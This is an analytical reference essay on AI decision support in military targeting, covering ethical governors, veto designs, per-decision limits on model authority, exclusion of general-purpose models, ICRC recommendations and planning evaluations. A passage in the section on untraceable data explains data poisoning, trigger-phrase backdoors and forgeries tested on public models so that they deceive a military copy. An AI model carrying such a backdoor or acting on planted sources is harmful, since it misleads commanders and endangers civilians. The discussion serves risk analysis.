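The US Air Force already lets software take control of a fighter from its pilot to steer it away from the ground. According to Air Combat Command, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System should activate only when a collision would otherwise follow. AFRL, the service's research laboratory, credits it with saving 11 pilots between its introduction on F-16s in 2014 and July 2020. Defence Blog notes that pilots can still override it. Software that could veto strikes would face a harder problem. Every pilot wants to avoid the ground, and terrain does not move, while a barracks can become a clinic within a week and a false warning can let an enemy escape.

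Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed an "ethical governor" to apply similar protection to autonomous weapons. The governor checks each attack that a robot's other software proposes. It permits fire only if the attack violates no prohibition in the law of war or the rules of engagement, and the mission's rules require the attack.

*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes how a human could overrule the governor. An operator who wants to fire against its advice must first acknowledge, by ticking a box, each rule the attack would break, which the system lists with an explanation. A second authorised person, ideally the operator's superior, must also approve. The operator explicitly accepts responsibility, and the system reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities, so the operator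 knows that others will soon review the decision. One person can stop an attack without prior explanation, using a control that Arkin described to Communications of the ACM as "a big red button that says 'don't shoot'".

In Arkin and colleagues' prototype, an override reverses whatever the governor has decided, so it can either release a weapon or restrain it. A one-way veto is simpler. The weapon fires only if a human approves and the software does not object. Arkin and colleagues also write that it may be wise to leave out the override that permits fire, so that the system can err only by not firing.

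The test checked little beyond whether the screens worked. An experimenter played an inexperienced user in two simulated missions, one modelled on a 2006 gathering of Taliban fighters in a cemetery, and the software displayed the right rules. The test did not measure whether operators who see the rules make better decisions.

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, think Arkin's governor is designed to do too much, because software that must judge whether civilian harm is proportionate to military gain can go wrong in many ways. Their alternative, "minimally-just" AI, would recognise a short list of things that a weapon must not hit: protected symbols such as the red cross, protected sites, and people who are surrendering or out of the fight. The weapon would abort a strike that a human had ordered if one of these appeared unexpectedly in the target area, but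 it would never choose a target or start an attack.

The short list makes the software easier to test, but it doesn't protect most civilians, such as a family living beside a warehouse, because they display no emblem. Galliott and Scholz also suggest loading the locations of schools and hospitals into weapons, but a stored list can be out of date, as the targeting records reportedly were at Minab. A weapon that checked such a list would also have failed to identify the school there, unless its camera could recognise it.

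Both designs put the check in or near the weapon. In a system like Maven, the same check could come between the commander's approval and the order to the firing unit. A warning could hold the order until someone resolved the warning, or send the decision to a higher commander, as the American targeting manual already requires when expected collateral damage passes a threshold. The check would also support the existing legal duty to take feasible precautions.

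A generative model could search reports for signs of civilians and link each warning to its source. Checking the source of an invented warning would take an officer a few minutes, whereas an invented reason to strike could lead to deaths if nobody notices the error. Using language models to raise warnings is therefore more defensible than using them to nominate targets, even if they are equally unreliable at both.

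### Objections and replies

A model that performed well in one war may perform badly in another. Some clinicians raised a similar objection, doubting that a formula from elsewhere would suit their patients. Grove and Meehl replied that a formula that beats clinicians by 20% in several places will probably still beat them in a new one, even if it loses some accuracy there, and that the clinicians' own experience comes from elsewhere too. A clinic can also check the formula by recording its hits and misses for a few hundred cases.

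That reply is weaker in war because an enemy, unlike a patient, will change its behaviour to defeat a formula. A clinic also usually learns what happened to its patients, but a command learns far less about buildings it leaves alone than about those it bombs, so false warnings would be the errors least likely to come to light. In a new campaign, warnings could start as advisory and become binding once staff have checked enough of them, including a sample of those that stopped strikes.

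An enemy who knows about a veto can exploit it by painting a red cross on an ammunition truck. Galliott and Scholz reply that this is already a war crime, and that checking suspicious emblems with the Red Cross would help to expose it. The weapon they propose also reacts only to protected objects that the targeting staff did not expect, so an emblem no longer stops the strike once staff have established that it is false. This exception works better for a building than for a truck that will be gone in an hour, and it lets officers bypass the veto on a real hospital by declaring that they expected it.

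Subtler tricks might also fool the image recognition. One team altered stop signs so that an algorithm read them as speed-limit signs every time. Galliott and Scholz cite a second team that found no such failures in software that first has to locate the sign in a scene. They want governments to share the code and images so that outsiders can find and fix weaknesses, though an enemy could study the same material. They concede that the question needs more research.

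Officers may also read the absence of a warning as clearance to strike. Software that recognises only emblems and listed sites would give no warning about most civilian homes, and a reviewer short of time could easily forget that. Arkin's requirement of a positive reason to attack guards against this mistake better than a veto alone.

The most troubling objection is that requiring commanders to give reasons for refusing a recommendation may punish them for sound doubts. An experienced officer may notice that something is wrong before being able to explain it, and having to write down a weak reason would add to the career risk of overriding the software. Evidence from the courts makes this risk credible. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. Recommendations to be lenient raised the number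 of lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in marginal cases. This fits Albright's explanation that a recommendation reduces judges' liability for mistakes. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Misconduct by defendants awaiting trial hardly changed, so public pressure made judges follow the algorithm more often without clearly improving results.

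A one-way rule avoids much of this danger. An officer who wants to fire despite a warning would have to give reasons, but one who declines to strike would not. The doubts that are hardest to put into words are often about whether to strike at all, and officers would not have to justify those in writing. But the rule wouldn't protect an officer whose superiors count refused strikes, so a command that adopted it would also have to keep those counts out of promotion decisions.

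## The case for limits set by type of decision

A one-way veto gives warnings more force than target nominations. Some researchers would extend that idea by setting the software's permitted role separately for each kind of decision. Under their approach, a model might reroute fuel trucks with little supervision but could only supply facts for a decision on using a nuclear weapon. This is stricter than the Department of War's policy, which lets software recommend anything as long as a person decides. It is looser than a ban on language models in headquarters, because supporters accept them for some work.

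Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025) give the main statement of this case in *AI for Military Decision-Making*, a CSET report for commanders who coordinate many units across a campaign. They ask commanders to judge each use of a tool by its scope, its data and the people who will work with it. They don't say how strongly advice on each kind of decision may bind commanders, so anyone who wants firm limits has to work those out separately.

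In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) give a more philosophical reason for judging uses one at a time. They compare two commercial intelligence tools. One recognises faces, so ethnic bias is an obvious worry. The other summarises intercepted Russian speech and is more likely to err by flagging a harmless local expression as suspicious. They also point out that an intelligence tool and a target-nominating tool can make the same mistake with different consequences. That is a good reason to sort by decision instead of by technology, since a misidentified truck may waste an analyst's afternoon if it appears in a weekly report but can get people killed if it appears in a strike folder.

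### Scope, data and users

A tool passes the scope test if its developers have defined what it is for and tested it in the conditions where a unit will use it. Probasco and colleagues give the example of software that finds flooded buildings in overhead images. A model trained on images of Houston may do badly in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. Similarly, models that forecast shopping and traffic began to fail in 2020 because the pandemic changed people's habits.

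Probasco and colleagues are even more wary of prediction, unless it rests on physics. Software can compute where a ballistic missile will land because the physical laws are well understood and the data apply directly. Weather also follows physical laws, and instruments measure it constantly, yet forecasts are reliable for only a week or so. An enemy commander follows no such laws, and they compare answering "What will my enemy do next?" to predicting an opponent's move in rock, paper, scissors. If the opponent picks at random, even a perfect model will be right only one time in three.

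The data test is whether the records behind a conclusion can support it. A model built to predict violent uprisings from social media has a huge number of posts to learn from, but what it can learn is limited by the number of uprisings, which is at most a few hundred. Commanders also have gaps in the data about their own forces. A unit with poor communications may report wrong positions, and one busy sensor can supply most of the data for a whole area. Simulated data can fill such gaps for missiles and ships, whose behaviour engineers can test, but it is much less useful for political choices, which nobody can rerun.

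Language models have improved a great deal since CSET published the report in April 2025, so its warnings about hallucination may be partly out of date. The data test is less dated, because a stronger model may reason better about past wars but still has only the same wars to learn from.

The third test concerns the people who use the tool. Probasco and colleagues imagine a language model that summarises reports for a trained intelligence officer. The same tool becomes unsafe when a senior commander uses it, because the commander lacks the background to notice a missed indicator or an invented claim. They also warn that language models make up reasons for their recommendations, usually ones that fit what the user expects. Research they cite found that such explanations can make people more willing to accept wrong advice. Asking a model to justify a nomination may therefore protect an officer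 less than it seems to.

Probasco and colleagues take their example of a good rule from the US Navy's Close-In Weapon System, a gun that defends ships at short range. It can fire on its own, but crews enable that setting only under strict conditions and a well-known protocol. Probasco and colleagues want similar rules for decision support. Commanders would specify when and where a staff may use a tool, and withdraw it if conditions change in ways that affect its performance.

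### Six decisions compared

Turning these tests into limits requires four more questions about each decision: whether a commander can undo it, how soon anyone will know if it was right, how much relevant data exist, and how far the answer depends on values, which data can't settle. The table is this reference's own application of the view, and Probasco and colleagues might rate some decisions differently. The last column uses the six steps of binding strength, from information (1) to execution without approval (6).

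| Decision | Can a commander undo it? | How soon can anyone check the outcome? | Relevant data | Value judgement | Highest binding strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply routing | Usually; a truck can turn round | Hours or days | Plentiful but scattered | Low, until supplies run short | 4 (default); 6 for routine loads far from the fighting |
| Intelligence summary | Yes, until someone acts on it | Minutes for what it states; perhaps never for what it omits | Plenty of text, skewed by sensors and deception | Moderate: what to leave out | 1 (information) |
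| Course of action | Only until forces move | Weeks, and the rejected plans remain untested | Scarce | High: which risks to take, and with whose lives | 2 (unranked options) |
| Target nomination | Before the strike, not after | Hours to confirm an object; longer, if ever, to confirm its use | Many images of vehicles; few verified records of who uses a building | High: what is worth attacking | 2 (unranked options) |
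| Estimate of civilian harm | The estimate, but not the deaths | Days for blast damage; months or never for deaths | Good on weapons, thin on who is inside | Low for the count; very high for how many deaths to accept | 5 (refusal only with reasons) for a warning; 1 for a reassuring estimate |
| Nuclear use | No | Too late to help | Almost none | Very high | 1 (information), such as a missile's track |

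Supply routing gets the loosest limit because mistakes show up quickly and staff can usually correct them. Even here, a command would have to start with a tighter limit and loosen it over time. At the conference Harper covered, Stanley said that the department is not yet good at integrating its supply chains, which may make much of the data hard for software to use.

Courses of action get a much tighter limit because nobody can build a record of how well a model ranks them. *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, contrasts them with image recognition. If software labels an object a tank, a person can check the label against the sensor data. Nobody can know in advance whether a plan will work, and even a failed plan may have been the best one available. Human planners have no such record either, but a staff officer can explain the advice and answer for it. *AI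 Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It’s Not* (Denzel, 2026) adds that plausible AI-written plans can hide where someone still has to make judgments and set priorities. Under a step-two limit, the software could draft plans, and the human staff would compare them and recommend one.

The limit on target nominations is stricter than reported US practice in Iran. According to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If Claude did the ranking, it worked at step three. Staff need some order in which to work through 1,000 candidates, but a language model need not provide it. In *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), a design for the Brazilian armed forces, an agent helps prioritise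 targets by criteria the command has already set, such as how long the opportunity will last. Ordinary sorting software could apply many such criteria, and staff could check the result.

An estimate of civilian harm depends on how far a blast reaches, which engineers can test, and on how many people are inside a building at night, which is often a guess. A high estimate should therefore bind commanders more than a low one, because a low estimate may only reflect missing data.

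In decisions about nuclear use, a computed missile track is the kind of prediction that Probasco and colleagues trust most. A model is a less reliable guide to whether to retaliate, because it has no real nuclear exchange to learn from. The only two wartime nuclear attacks took place in 1945, against a country that could not respond in kind.

Reversibility alone would be a poor guide to any of these limits. The Navy's gun can operate at step six, even though nobody can recall its shells. The justification is that its calculations rest largely on physics, that losing the ship would also be irreversible, and that a crew may have only seconds to prevent that loss. Supporters of limits by type therefore also have to consider the harm that delay could cause.

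### Where small decisions settle large ones

An intelligence summary sits at step one, yet it can determine which targets a commander ever sees, as can the image recognition that shows Maven's analysts where to look. Some filter is unavoidable, since one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of Maxar's satellite imagery, the company's chief technology officer told CSIS in 2022. But a step-one tool works like a step-six tool for anything it filters out, because its decision is effectively final when the commander doesn't know there is anything to overrule.

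Staff could check the filter by reading a random sample of the reports it discards. If 1% of discarded reports mattered, a sample of 300 would miss all of them only about one time in twenty, so staff who find nothing important in 300 can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1%. Even a rate near 1% may be too high, since 1% of 100,000 discarded reports is 1,000. The check should be strictest for reports that contain signs of civilians.

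Supply plans can limit a commander's choices in a similar way. Each truck can turn round, but a thousand deliveries timed for the 14th can make it impossible to attack on the 10th. In August 1914 Helmuth von Moltke, the German chief of staff, told the Kaiser that the army could not switch its deployment from west to east, because the plans had taken a year to prepare. Software could replan much faster, but it couldn't instantly move fuel and ammunition already at the wrong depots.

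This case may soon matter in practice, because the Marines are testing a "logistics decision engine" for a whole theatre of war (Hlad, 2026, *Can AI help the Marines simplify sustainment in the Pacific?*). At that scale, supply is hard to separate from strategy. Hochfellner (2026) notes in *Operational Art In The Digital Age* that reinforcing one line of effort can exhaust another too early, while delay preserves strength but gives up initiative. A supply schedule that rules out a date or a line of advance should therefore count as a course of action. The software would have to offer alternative schedules and list the dates each one rules out, and the commander would choose among them.

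### When use spreads beyond the tests

The military now uses Maven for much more than its original purpose. War Room (2026), an Army War College publication, describes it as a tool for speeding up intelligence analysis that the military has since applied to targeting, logistics and disaster relief. Edwards (2026) reports in *Cameron Stanley* that by September the Pentagon was also using it for force readiness and budgeting data, and expanding it into modelling and simulation. Defense One quotes Stanley as saying it has replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems. Each new use may be sensible, but success at one task, such as finding vehicles in satellite images, is no evidence that a language model can do another, such as forecasting how much ammunition a division will need.

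Chat interfaces make it harder to limit a system to particular tasks because they accept any question. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, describe early demonstrations of an all-purpose "battle buddy" that would identify enemy units, analyse intelligence, write plans and send commands to drones. They expect operators to push such a product beyond the tasks its developers tested unless it has clear boundaries, and they want any military use of a language model to have a defined set of tasks.

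The CSET report proposes several ways to enforce those boundaries. People who use tools that support lethal decisions would take examinations, and their units would be certified regularly. A responsible AI officer, similar to a safety officer, would record and report errors. These measures are sensible but hard to reconcile with Hegseth's order to field new commercial models within 30 days of release, because each model needs new tests. If a supplier releases a model every two months and a command uses it for six tasks, the command needs 36 rounds of testing a year. The command could do less testing by keeping an older model for the riskiest tasks, but the order discourages this.

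### One system and many permissions

Separate limits for each type of decision may have little effect when one platform handles them all. An agent that plans a week of strikes might summarise reports, nominate targets, match them to aircraft and schedule the fuel in a single run. Errors would also build up from one stage to the next, as *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) warns. Suppose a chain has five stages and each is right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent and nobody catches them, all five stages will be right only 77% of the time. Each stage could therefore pass its own test while the whole chain remained too unreliable to use.

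Supporters can reply that permissions can be set by task even within one platform. In the Brazilian design, a central component splits a request into subtasks and gives each to a specialised agent, which can reach only some of the data and tools. A human must approve any recommendation that would affect weapons. INSS's *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering*, from the US National Defense University, likewise argues that constraints work better when built into interfaces, escalation thresholds and command workflows than when applied through occasional outside reviews. Under the limits in the table, a logistics agent could change a delivery schedule, while a targeting agent could only add a candidate to a folder. An agent that checks for civilians could hold an order to fire but not release one.

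This is a good answer to the worry that one platform must have one set of powers, although the Brazilian design is only a proposal. It doesn't deal with accumulated errors, which a command can measure only by testing the whole chain, including the people in it. Permissions also limit an agent's actions more easily than its suggestions. An agent that may only summarise can still write that a warehouse is the most important target in the district, which amounts to a recommendation to the officer who reads it. A command under pressure to produce more targets could also relabel its nomination tool as a summary tool, so someone outside that command should control the permissions.

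## The case for keeping general-purpose models out of targeting

An agent that is only allowed to summarise may still steer an officer towards a target, so one answer is to keep general-purpose models out of targeting altogether. Under this rule, a language model could schedule fuel trucks, for example, but it could not nominate a person or building for attack, rank the nominations or write the case for a strike, even if a human approved the result.

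The most detailed technical argument comes from the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit whose chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, previously worked on the safety of nuclear, defence and aviation systems. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) conclude that it may be necessary to separate military AI from commercial foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Human rights organisations ask for more. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system, generative or not, as the basis for targeting decisions until states meet conditions on data, human control and reliability. Access Now's *Joint statement on AI in warfare*, backed by 137 organisations including Amnesty International, calls on states to halt the use of AI in targeting. It also calls on companies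 to stop selling language models for any military decision-making until there is genuine accountability and oversight, which would rule out using them to route fuel trucks. A rule limited to targeting is easier to defend because its supporters don't have to show that misrouting a truck is as dangerous as a mistaken strike.

### Testing a model that will answer anything

To certify a safety-critical system, engineers write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined environment. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West point out that aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and that no standard test exists for vehicles in general. Likewise, a model's scores on general puzzles are poor evidence that it can tell a barracks from a clinic.

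Safety engineers also set numerical targets. The lowest of the four standard levels allows a protective function to fail in 1 to 10% of the cases where it is needed, and the highest allows at most 0.01%. About 300 trials without a failure support a rate below 1%, but a rate below 0.01% takes about 30,000. A laboratory can test a valve that many times, but for a question such as "Which buildings in this district should we strike?", a staff would need 30,000 realistic cases with known right answers, and those cases would have to resemble the next war. Users can also word the question in countless ways and attach different documents each time.

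The law of war requires attackers to anticipate and limit the effects of the means they use. Human Rights Watch argues that a force can't meet this duty if it can't foresee how its software will behave, even when a particular strike harms no civilians. *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (Cummings, 2025) proposes banning generative AI from controlling, directing or guiding any weapon until researchers can model and predict its hallucinations.

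Tests of one model may also be a poor guide to how its replacement will behave. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) tested publicly available models in simulated conflicts. The models tended to target civilian and dual-use sites, and they differed enough that the choice of model would affect which targets a staff considered. These simulations can't establish Maven's error rate, though.

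### Data that nobody can trace

A commercial language model learns first from a vast number of web pages and then from people who score its answers. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that outsiders can tamper with both stages. An attacker can plant pages that developers are likely to collect, which is called poisoning, and a hostile or careless scorer can reward bad answers.

Tampering can also create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. For example, a model might describe convoys accurately for years but call any convoy a relief column if the reports about it contain one unusual phrase. Ordinary tests would miss the backdoor because they wouldn't include the phrase. Military buyers normally guard against sabotage through traceability, a record of everything that went into a product during its development, but Khlaaf and colleagues find that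 commercial models lack such a record. Their evidence on poisoning consists of researchers' demonstrations from 2023 and 2024, which show that such attacks are feasible but not that anyone has sabotaged a model used for targeting.

An enemy may be able to mislead a targeting model by planting false information in the public sources it reads, without touching its training data. The contractor Primer Technologies has advertised software that writes targeting reports automatically from such sources, which are full of rumour and deliberate deception. Human analysts fall for planted stories too, but anyone can buy access to the public version of a commercial model and test a forgery on it until it works. Attacks that succeed on one model can transfer to others, so the same forgery may fool the military copy even if that copy runs on a classified network that outsiders can't query.

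Personal data in commercial models create a different danger. Developers train these models partly on text that identifies people, scraped from the web or bought from data brokers, and attackers can extract some of it by querying the model. Khlaaf and colleagues cite a study in which efforts to make a model "unlearn" a person's record instead allowed an attacker to reconstruct it. They worry that an adversary could use commercial models to find and track people, including a country's own citizens. Guyot and Moyes (2026) wrote *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* for Article 36, a group that campaigns for limits on weapons. They want everyone to have the right to keep their personal data out of targeting systems.

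This objection is weaker against a system like Maven than it first appears. The main danger to a civilian comes from the phone record or intercepted message that the software retrieves, and the same record would be dangerous in an ordinary database. Memorised data could add a subtler risk, because a false link the model has learned between a name and an armed group might affect a summary without appearing in any file an officer could check.

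### One clear story from conflicting reports

In Democracy Now!'s August 2026 interview *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Khlaaf described an Israeli case that the Associated Press had investigated. A language model translating intercepted Arabic mistranslated a reference to a payment as "payload", and people went onto a target list as a result. Someone caught the mistake, but an officer who can't read the original sees only a well-formed sentence about a payload, with no sign that the translation is doubtful. A human translator can make the same mistake, but can also write "unclear" in the margin. Designers could have a model mark doubtful words too, though they would need to test whether it marks the right ones.

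Human Rights Watch, citing Ingvild Bode's research on algorithmic bias, warns that the person using an inference may not be able to see that it is unreliable, and later reports may not show it either. The commander then applies the law to a description of the situation that may be wrong in ways the screen doesn't reveal.

Agents make this harder to detect. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) imagines a drone that shows four vehicles, a patrol that reports "a small convoy" and intercepted fuel requests that must be reconciled with both. Older software would probably follow rules that people wrote in advance and display the reading with the highest confidence. An agent can decide that the mismatch matters, send another sensor to look, judge when it has enough evidence and choose when to alert a person. It can also track which sensors proved reliable and give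 them more weight next time. An analyst used to make those judgements. Davidovic argues that by the time a commander sees the result, people have little left to judge in that part of the chain.

Davidovic concludes that agents cannot justifiably fuse data or manage battles in lethal settings under current or foreseeable conditions, although she considers a ban unrealistic. Commanders have always relied on their staffs to judge when to stop searching for information, but if an agent makes that decision, nobody in the headquarters may be able to explain it. Davidovic acknowledged in April that it was unclear how far militaries had gone with such agents, but the Pentagon had already included Agent Network in its January strategy, and it launched the project in June.

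### A longer list of people and places

Software that recommends targets also changes how many people and places a military considers attacking. Suppose a district has 100,000 residents, of whom 500 are fighters. A program screens everyone, correctly flagging 90% of the fighters and wrongly flagging 1% of the others. Its list would contain 450 fighters and 995 civilians. The program classifies almost 99% of the residents correctly, yet more than two-thirds of the names on its list are wrong. Reviewers who caught nine in ten of these mistakes would still leave about 100 civilians on the list, most of whom the staff would probably never have investigated without the software.

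A military could respond by hiring more reviewers or screening fewer people. Human Rights Watch fears that it will instead cut the time spent reviewing each case, and argues that a force that creates its own time pressure can't use that pressure as an excuse for failing to take precautions. The same arithmetic applies to any screening program, including Lavender, the Israeli system that reportedly nominated tens of thousands of people. A language model can widen the search because it can interpret messages and reports that older programs could not, and can assess anyone mentioned in them.

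| Objection | What applies to any targeting software | What a general-purpose language model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | The next war may not resemble the test data | No fixed task, and answers that vary with the wording |
| Tampering | Enemies can deceive sensors and plant false records | Untraceable training data, and a public version to practise on |
| Personal data | Phone records and intercepts can put civilians on lists | Memorised records that outsiders may extract |
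| Persuasive output | A score or a box on a map can look too certain | Written reasons, and one smooth account of conflicting reports |
| Scale | Small error rates produce many mistakes in a large population | Cheap screening of anyone who appears in a text |

A rule against general-purpose models would therefore leave much of the danger in place. Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge that neither Lavender nor Gospel, another Israeli targeting system, was a foundation model, so the rule would have allowed both. The proposals from Human Rights Watch and from Guyot and Moyes avoid this gap by covering all AI-driven targeting, but they would also block narrow tools that a military staff can test.

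### What the Red Cross asks for

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which states have mandated to promote the law of war, does not seek a general ban on AI decision support. The ICRC's April 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* set out 16 preliminary recommendations for keeping human judgement in decisions on the use of force. The ICRC accepts that well-designed tools, used carefully, may reduce harm to civilians.

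The ICRC says militaries must never build AI decision-support tools into nuclear command and control, or use them to generate target profiles or recommendations that feed directly into weapons that attack people without further human intervention. It adds that other uses may need to be excluded, and that a force should first ask whether it ought to use such a tool for the task at all.

For permitted uses, the ICRC asks officers to check the software's output against all other information reasonably available, and not to use it as the sole basis for a legal assessment. Designers should let users challenge an output and see how it follows from the data. Forces should retest a tool whenever its purpose or function changes, and suspend it if a review finds problems with its reliability or safety. The ICRC also recommends "tactical patience", which can mean slowing parts of the process to leave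 time for thought.

The ICRC's position on autonomous weapons is much firmer. It wants a binding international ban on those that target people, and it warned in an August 2026 working paper that such weapons would endanger wounded and surrendering combatants (ICRC, 2026).

One of the ICRC's 16 recommendations is nevertheless close to AI Now's position. It would restrict each tool to tasks and contexts for which the tool has passed specific and rigorous tests. If nobody can adequately test a general-purpose model on open-ended target selection, as Khlaaf and West argue, this recommendation rules out that use without a separate ban.

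### Replies to exclusion

Supporters of wide use reply that unaided staffs also bomb the wrong buildings. Khlaaf and West reject average human performance as the safety standard, partly because AI fails in ways that differ unpredictably from human failures. A model with the same average error rate as human staffs can still be riskier, because it can repeat one misreading in every command that uses it, while a staff's misreading may stay in one headquarters.

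But they go too far in setting the comparison aside. They note that the early risk standards dealt with technologies such as nuclear power, which human labour could not replace. People can and do select targets by hand, and if they kill more civilians that way, excluding the software will lead to more deaths. Finding out requires error rates for both methods on the same cases. Khlaaf herself told Democracy Now! that baseline accuracy and reliability were 30 to 60%, but she named no model, task or test, so her estimate does not provide such a rate.

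A narrow model is easier to defend, and Khlaaf and colleagues accept that models built for one military purpose are more effective at it. However, many "military" models weren't built that way. According to AI Now Institute's *Researchers sound alarm on dual use AI for defense*, some companies are proposing commercial models already trained on commercial data. Fine-tuning, or further training on specialised data, can improve such a model at one job, but it doesn't make the original data's history traceable or reliably remove a backdoor.

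Even so, whether a staff can test a model depends heavily on the task. A command could restrict a general-purpose model to one question, such as whether a report mentions children at a given address, and count its mistakes on thousands of old reports. That might not expose a backdoor, but it would answer much of the objection to open-ended use. The restriction would also remove the flexibility that makes these models attractive to commanders.

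The most serious drawback of excluding general-purpose models would be losing tools that flag schools and hospitals. The ICRC encourages militaries to develop software that alerts forces to civilians and recognises protective emblems. Guyot and Moyes answer that imagined benefits should not outweigh the harm civilians have suffered, and that the pattern so far has been more attacks with little human evaluation. Their answer is a good reason to doubt promises about software that nominates targets, but a weaker reason to forbid software that can only warn against strikes.

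A ban on recommending attacks would still allow warnings, whereas the halt that Access Now and its co-signatories demand would cover all AI in targeting, including warnings. Allowing warnings carries a risk, because a system that tracks civilians to protect them collects much the same data as one that looks for people to attack. A command would have to keep that data away from its target nominators.

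In *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, Küsters and Conradie (2026) argue that the main failure is in governance, because incentives, political pressure and opaque systems undermine the people responsible for oversight. The journalist Brian Hudson proposes a "civilian stop rule" instead of a ban. Credible evidence of grave civilian harm would trigger a temporary suspension of the system in comparable missions, an independent review and a public explanation of the software's part in the strike. Investigators would not first have to prove that the software was at fault, which could take months if the records are secret. But the rule would apply only after civilians had been harmed, whereas exclusion would require the military to show that a model was fit for targeting before using it.

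## How reliable the recommendations are

Whether to keep these models out of targeting depends partly on whether software or staff make more mistakes on the same cases. After the trial that Richards and Arrington cite, the US Air Force published such a comparison for planning. In September 2025, at a Las Vegas site run by its Nellis battle lab, it gave similar problems to American, Canadian and British operators and to AI tools from seven development teams. In the service's own account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley reports that the tools produced courses of action in under a minute and that 97% of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid". People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard.

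### What the Nellis sprints measured

Henley does not explain how the evaluators scored a plan. Richards and Arrington take "viable" to mean that a plan could work within constraints such as fuel and the mix of forces. A plan could pass that test and still send aircraft to the wrong warehouse, or be the worst of five workable plans. The result therefore supports using software to draft options, but not to choose among them.

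The comparison is also between the best tool and typical human performance. The Air Force did not publish the other tools' scores or how many plans the percentages were based on. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the output as "about 80% solutions".

Conditions favoured the software in other ways. Colonel John Ohlund, whose team led the experiment, listed several in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The winning company prepared the data from every spreadsheet and all the written guidance. The operators had about 20 pages to read beforehand and an hour to solve problems that the organisers had deliberately chosen from outside the operators' normal training. One operator was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Tired people face unfamiliar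 problems in real wars too, so the software's ability to retain all 20 pages would be an advantage there. But someone would also have to prepare the data, and the comparison should include the time that takes.

The software looked less reliable in the previous sprint, in the summer of 2025, when the task was to match weapons to targets. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that people produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds, but that some of the software's plans would not work. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) describes the errors as subtle. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* gives the example of the software proposing infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather.

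The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". The software could match people and still produce unworkable plans, since people produce them too. In one case 70% of its recommendations were valid, and the department says a single change to the algorithm would have raised that above 90%. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. At 70% validity, about 90 of each 300 would be invalid, and an officer who tried to check all 6,000 within the same hour would have 0.6 seconds for each. Somebody has to shorten such a list, and if the software does it, a tool that was supposed to offer options is in effect ranking them.

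The 97% figure doesn't show that developers had fixed the problem with clouds. Henley reports that the September simulation could not fully include weather, so staff introduced effects such as airfield closures and delays by hand. Drafting courses of action was also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan. If each step succeeded 97% of the time and nobody caught the failures, about 67% of plans would be free of errors. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

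In the first sprint, in April 2025, AI reportedly made planning seven times faster and made no more mistakes than people did. The Air Force ran another sprint in July 2026. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes software that measured crews in real time with and without the companies' tools, but gives no accuracy figures.

These results don't show how well generative AI in particular performs, because the Air Force did not identify the companies or their models, and conventional optimisation software can also match weapons to targets. Ohlund's team watched for hallucinations in September and saw none. That is encouraging, but the tools worked from a small set of prepared documents, which is much easier than reconciling hundreds of conflicting reports.

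### Reading a full set of planning papers

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, in which models start as a human staff does, with a pile of documents and no agreed statement of the problem. It tested 20 models on mission analysis, the stage at which a staff works out its tasks, limits, risks and unknowns before anyone proposes a plan. Most of the team work at Scale AI, which sells AI to the Pentagon. Military planners wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents, some of them incomplete or contradictory. They also wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail items, each describing a requirement that a sound brief should meet or a mistake that it should avoid.

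The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right. Across the 16 models in the main comparison, briefs included 58% of the required points that a single document stated outright, 49% of those that needed several documents, and 33% of those that needed inference. The models were good at listing constraints, passing 72% of those items, and worst at identifying what the commander still needed to find out, passing 31%.

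In one fictional crisis, American forces are protecting civilians in Cuba. A brief by Claude Opus 5 listed the regime's weaknesses in one section and recommended publishing evidence of killings in another. It never explained how protecting civilians would weaken the regime's control, which was the point of the operation. It also replaced the names of seven partner governments with "willing regional partners". Every sentence in the brief could match the documents, and the staff would still lack the information it needed.

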